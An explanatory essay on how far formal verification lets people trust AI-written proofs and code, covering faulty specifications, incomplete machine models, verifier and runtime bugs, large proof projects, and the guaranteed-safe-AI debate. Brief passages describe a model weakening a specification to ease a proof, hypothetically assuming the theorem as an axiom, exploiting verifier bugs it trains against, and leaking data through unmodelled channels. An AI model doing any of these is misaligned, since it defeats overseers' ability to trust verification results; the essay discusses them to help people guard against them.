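When a sound verifier accepts an output, the output meets the written specification on the machine the verifier assumes. An overseer can rely on that acceptance only if the specification, the model of the machine and the verifier itself are all right. These three form the trusted base, and a mistake in any of them can let a bad output through with a valid proof. AI systems now write proofs about widely used software and famous theorems, so much of an overseer's remaining work is checking the trusted base, especially the specification.

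### The specification is wrong or empty

Suppose a sorting program's specification requires only that each number in the result is at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this specification. The specification should also require the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

A specification can also be empty because it assumes something impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. A language model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3^(*x* + 2) is 9 times 3^*x*. The model's translation made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the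 false claim.

Every translation-trained model in that test made such silent changes, and the ones that translated correct statements best made them most often. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's basic checks 89.5 percent of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5 percent of the time. In a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, other models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but these figures come from other researchers.

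Kleppmann expects AI agents to help translate between ordinary language and formal specifications, and considers the risk of losing something in translation manageable. The figures suggest that managing it will take substantial work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) warns that the model may also weaken a correct specification, because a weaker theorem is easier to prove.

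Two quick tests catch some of these mistakes. One is to look for an input that satisfies the specification's assumptions, which would have exposed the problem with 3^*x* = 5. The other is to check whether the specification rules out outputs known to be wrong. Trying an empty list would have exposed the fault in the sorting specification.

### The model leaves something out

A proof about a program is really a proof about a mathematical model of it. Binary search, for example, finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the part that remains. If that part runs from position *low* to position *high*, the middle is (*low* + *high*)/2. In a model where whole numbers have no maximum size, this is always a valid position.

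In Java, an ordinary whole number can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If *low* is 1.5 billion and *high* is 1.6 billion, their sum wraps around to −1,194,967,296, and the program halves that and looks for an entry at position −597,483,648. This overflow went unnoticed in Java's standard library for nearly a decade, and a proof that assumed unlimited numbers would not have revealed it.

The gap can be much wider when a language model writes the formal model of the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to model the part of the database Etcd that keeps copies of data consistent across machines. Etcd does this with an algorithm called Raft, and Claude essentially returned the specification from the Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In this benchmark, leading language models' specifications scored nearly 100 percent for syntax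 but about 46 percent for matching the real system.

Testing the model against the program helps catch differences between them. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions into Lean from CPython, the program that runs most Python code. They ran each copy and the original on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent reviewed the work. The copies include details such as arithmetic that wraps around past 2^64. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed. The project had covered 16 percent of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which described bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The proofs still depend on the tests having caught every important difference between copy and original.

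Another approach is to verify the compiled machine code, so that nobody has to trust the compiler or a translation of the source code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in many PCs and servers. The proof covers the program's execution from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

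That proof assumes that the program runs on one specific processor, that Linux never refuses it memory, and that nothing outside interferes with it. The theorem guarantees how every run ends if it reaches the program's main function, but it doesn't rule out the program crashing or getting stuck before then, while the standard C library is starting up. Someone who heard only that the program had been verified "end to end" would probably not expect that.

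### The verifier has a bug

The program described earlier reads *a*[*i* − *j*] from an array with ten elements. If *i* and *j* each lie in [0, 9], the correct rule for subtraction gives [−9, 9]. A programmer might implement this rule wrongly by subtracting the smallest values from each other and the largest from each other. The analyser would then get [0 − 0, 9 − 9], or [0, 0], and accept the access. But if *i* is 0 and *j* is 9, the program reads element −9, which doesn't exist.

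A bug in the verifier is especially serious if the producer is training against that verifier, because training rewards any program that exploits the bug. Running several independent checkers, as people did for the Riemann proof, reduces this risk.

But the software that runs a verified program can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random testing of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run, and the zlib proof did not cover the runtime.

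*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* proposes that AI systems write software with proofs and that a verified compiler turn it into machine code. It says that users would then have to trust only the specification and the proof checker. They would also have to trust the processor model that the compiler's correctness proof relies on and, as the zlib case shows, the runtime.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

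In the largest test so far of AI-written proofs on existing software, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic ran the project with Theorem, a formal methods company, and announced it in October in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs (fuzzing).

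Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes its input to the library. The project automatically turned these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB. For every such input, the compiled program has to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

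This is a much stronger claim than passing the fuzz test, since there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size. Suppose a bug appears only when four particular bytes have specific values. A random input has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it, so a fuzzer that tries 10,000 inputs a second would take about five days on average. If eight bytes have to match, it would take about 58 million years. Real fuzzers do much better because they build on inputs that reached new parts of the code, but they can still miss rare combinations that a proof has to cover.

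The search for proofs found many bugs that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, puts the number in the hundreds and says that Claude also prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A library with such a bug can't be proved crash-free until someone fixes the bug, so the proof covers only the repaired version and guarantees nothing to people still using the old one.

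The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. In one example from OpenNET, the proof for a compiled program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The whole collection is about 900 times as long as the proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code. That proof took experts 20 person-years, but it shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, not just that it doesn't crash.

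The no-crash proofs hold under several conditions:

- The program must call the library in the way the fuzz test does. An application that uses other functions, or the same functions in another order, may reach code that the proof doesn't cover.
- It must run on a RISC-V processor, a type that is still rare in PCs and servers, and in the project's model of Linux.
- It can't use several threads at once or load libraries while it runs.
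- The hardware must work properly.

As Leip points out, the project also used musl, a simpler C library than the glibc found on most Linux computers. On the processor Leip's team used, glibc's function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, while the musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. The proofs therefore don't apply directly to the copies of these libraries that most people run, although fixing a bug in the source code fixes it for everyone who updates.

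A no-crash specification also misses bugs that produce wrong results without crashing. A decompression library that returns the wrong text and exits normally meets the specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs break a program's implicit rules but rarely cause the failures that automatic tools look for.

In two cases, the project covered more than crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the standard for its data format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it followed a formal description of how CPython behaves. To test the description, the project ran 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results matched 99.95 percent of the time, and OpenNET says the roughly 850 differences were known edge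 cases.

### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Verifying mathematics requires a smaller trusted base than verifying software, because a theorem about numbers involves no processor or operating system. People could rely on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, once a verifier accepts it, even if nobody could read it in full.

In 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Claude worked on the proof for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. It followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, occasionally told Claude what to work on next.

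Checking Wiles's proof by hand was slow. He presented it in June 1993, and two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it and published the corrected proof in 1995.

A reader of the Lean proof can check two things and leave the rest to the computer. One is the statement, because a small change can make a theorem much easier to prove. If the statement said that the equation has no solutions for *some* *n* greater than 2, rather than for *every* such *n*, it would follow from the case *n* = 3, which mathematicians settled in the eighteenth century. An automatic comparison confirmed that the statement Claude proved matches the one people had already written in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

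The other is the list of axioms, the claims that the proof assumes. If nobody checked this list, Claude could have added Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and finished in one line. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Readers don't have to check the thousands of definitions Claude wrote to trust the final statement, because Fermat's statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. If Claude had defined some advanced concept wrongly, the theorems about that concept might not mean what their names suggest. But Lean would still have checked every step from the axioms to the final statement, so the final statement would still be true. Someone who wanted to reuse the intermediate theorems would have to check those definitions.

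The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes more care to check, because the statement depends on a less familiar definition. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and which mathematicians extend to all other complex numbers except 1. The hypothesis says that whenever ζ(*s*) = 0, either *s* is a negative even number or its real part is 1/2. If a library had defined the zeta function wrongly, say as a function that is never zero, the hypothesis would be trivially true and of no interest. Experts therefore have to check the definition as well as the statement. Mathlib helps by also proving familiar facts about its zeta function, such as ζ(2) = π²/6, which a wrong definition would probably contradict. This is still very little to read compared with the millions of lines in the proof of the hypothesis.

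The same division of work is possible for some software. *libshrincs* (2026) presents a cryptographic library in C with a security proof that an ordinary laptop checks in about four minutes. One command rejects unfinished proofs and any unproved assumption that is not on an approved list. For the security argument, reviewers can then concentrate on a few hundred lines that define what an attacker may do, what counts as a forgery and which assumptions about hash functions the proof relies on. These lines are not easy to read, so the library comes with a tutorial on the notation.

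### Could such guarantees make AI safe?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building AI safety on proofs of this kind. They argue that tests can't give enough assurance about an AI system whose failure could be catastrophic. Their alternative has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
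- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model

The world model can include uncertainty. The proof might then show that the probability of some harm stays below a set limit, instead of showing that the harm is impossible.

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs work on complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't provide for most situations that matter. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, nobody could measure the real world accurately enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees.

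An example shows the limits of each side's argument. A warehouse robot moves at up to 3 metres per second and must not hit anyone. In the world model, the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and people walk at up to 2 metres per second. Stopping from top speed takes 1.4 seconds, during which the robot covers 2.4 metres and a person walking towards it covers up to 2.8. If the robot always brakes when someone comes within 5.2 metres, a verifier can prove that it will stop before reaching them.

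If the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well, the robot takes 2.6 seconds to stop and the safe distance is 9.4 metres. The robot may then hit someone even though the proof is still valid.

Supporters of guaranteed safety can answer that the world model should be cautious. The proof could assume a wet floor, and a monitor could stop the robot if its brakes ever performed worse than the model allows. An abstract interpreter stays sound in a similar way, by including values that never occur, and it has a similar drawback. The robot would have to stop for people almost twice as far away, and in a busy warehouse it might hardly move.

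This answer works less well when nobody can say what a cautious model would include. Suppose the specification is that an AI system's advice must not manipulate its reader, or that a new molecule must not be dangerous. Manipulation has no agreed mathematical definition, and no complete model exists of how a molecule affects the human body. A model cautious enough to cover every possible effect would rule out all advice and all new molecules.

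A narrower proposal is to specify what the AI system can reach instead of the harm it might do. The earlier examples of the Airlock and L3M work this way. Proving that an agent can't send data over the network requires a complete model of the computer, but no theory of manipulation. If the model omits a channel, such as the time the agent takes to respond, the agent could still leak information through it. The agent could also still mislead the people who are allowed to read its answers.

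Since 2024, AI systems have strengthened Dalrymple and colleagues' case by making proofs, once a major obstacle, much easier to write. But the successes of 2026 described here all concern mathematics or software, where people can write down the rules in full. They don't answer Dickson's objection, which concerns the world model and the specification. At present, a proof can support a claim that an AI system's code stays within certain limits on a computer, but not a general claim that the system will do no harm.

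### Work that has usable specifications now

Formal mathematics is the clearest case, because a theorem's statement is its specification. The hard part is making sure that the formal statement matches the informal claim.

Generic software specifications, such as the requirement not to crash, are the easiest to use because nobody has to write a new one for each program. A contest to verify Rust's standard library shows the benefit. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that volunteers first wrote a separate contract for each function they covered, stating what it requires and guarantees. Growth levelled off around October 2025, when the contracts covered only a small part of the library. A tool called Autoharness then took over much of the work. It runs the verifier on every suitable function, considering all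 possible inputs, without changing the source code. The Rust Foundation describes the increase in scale as "an order of magnitude".

Some programs, such as zlib, have a published standard to follow. For others, an older program can serve as the specification. This is useful when an AI system has to make a program faster or rewrite it in another language, since the new version must give the same results as the old one. Using the old program this way also preserves its mistakes. Python has no precise written definition, as Andrews and Zhang point out, so in practice its meaning is whatever CPython does, including in odd cases that nobody planned.

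Other organisations have found one very important rule that is short enough to state exactly. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. The computers accept each transaction before carrying it out, so the sender might have spent the money in the meantime. The rule is that the sender of any accepted transaction must still be able to pay its fees when the network carries it out. Proving this for a model of the system took four person-weeks in July 2025, when people still had to write the proof by hand. Category Labs would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95 percent of that work.

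Even for ordinary code, someone has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus use the example of a queue that several parts of a program share. The specification might require that items leave in the order they arrived, that no part of the program waits forever, or only that memory stays intact. It also has to specify whether the computer can run out of memory. A proof of one of these properties gives little assurance about the others.

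Much of what people ask AI systems for has no usable specification. This includes advice, essays, product designs, summaries of evidence and judgements about which research to pursue. A verifier can check parts of this work, such as the calculations in a report, but its acceptance doesn't cover the report's conclusions.

### Do people judge verified work better?

There seems to be no published experiment in which people judged the same AI-written work with and without a formal verifier's verdict. In the closest study, by Kirchner and colleagues, people judged solutions more accurately when the producer had trained against a learned verifier. But those people saw only the solutions, so the study doesn't show how a verdict would have affected their judgments.

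The cases from mathematics are encouraging. After reviewing the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, accepted that the proof depends only on the axioms of mathematics. He expects similar tools to reduce referees' work and find errors in published papers. But Buzzard is an expert on both the theorem and Lean, and mathematicians already agreed on the theorem's statement. An engineer reviewing an unfamiliar program has neither comparable expertise nor an agreed statement of what the program should do.

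A verdict could also make people less careful. A reviewer who sees that a program has passed may skip reading the specification, which is now the part that most needs human attention. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same programs and showing the verdicts to only one group. Some of the programs should meet a specification that is subtly wrong. If the verdict helps, the group that sees it should work faster and approve no more of those programs than the other group.
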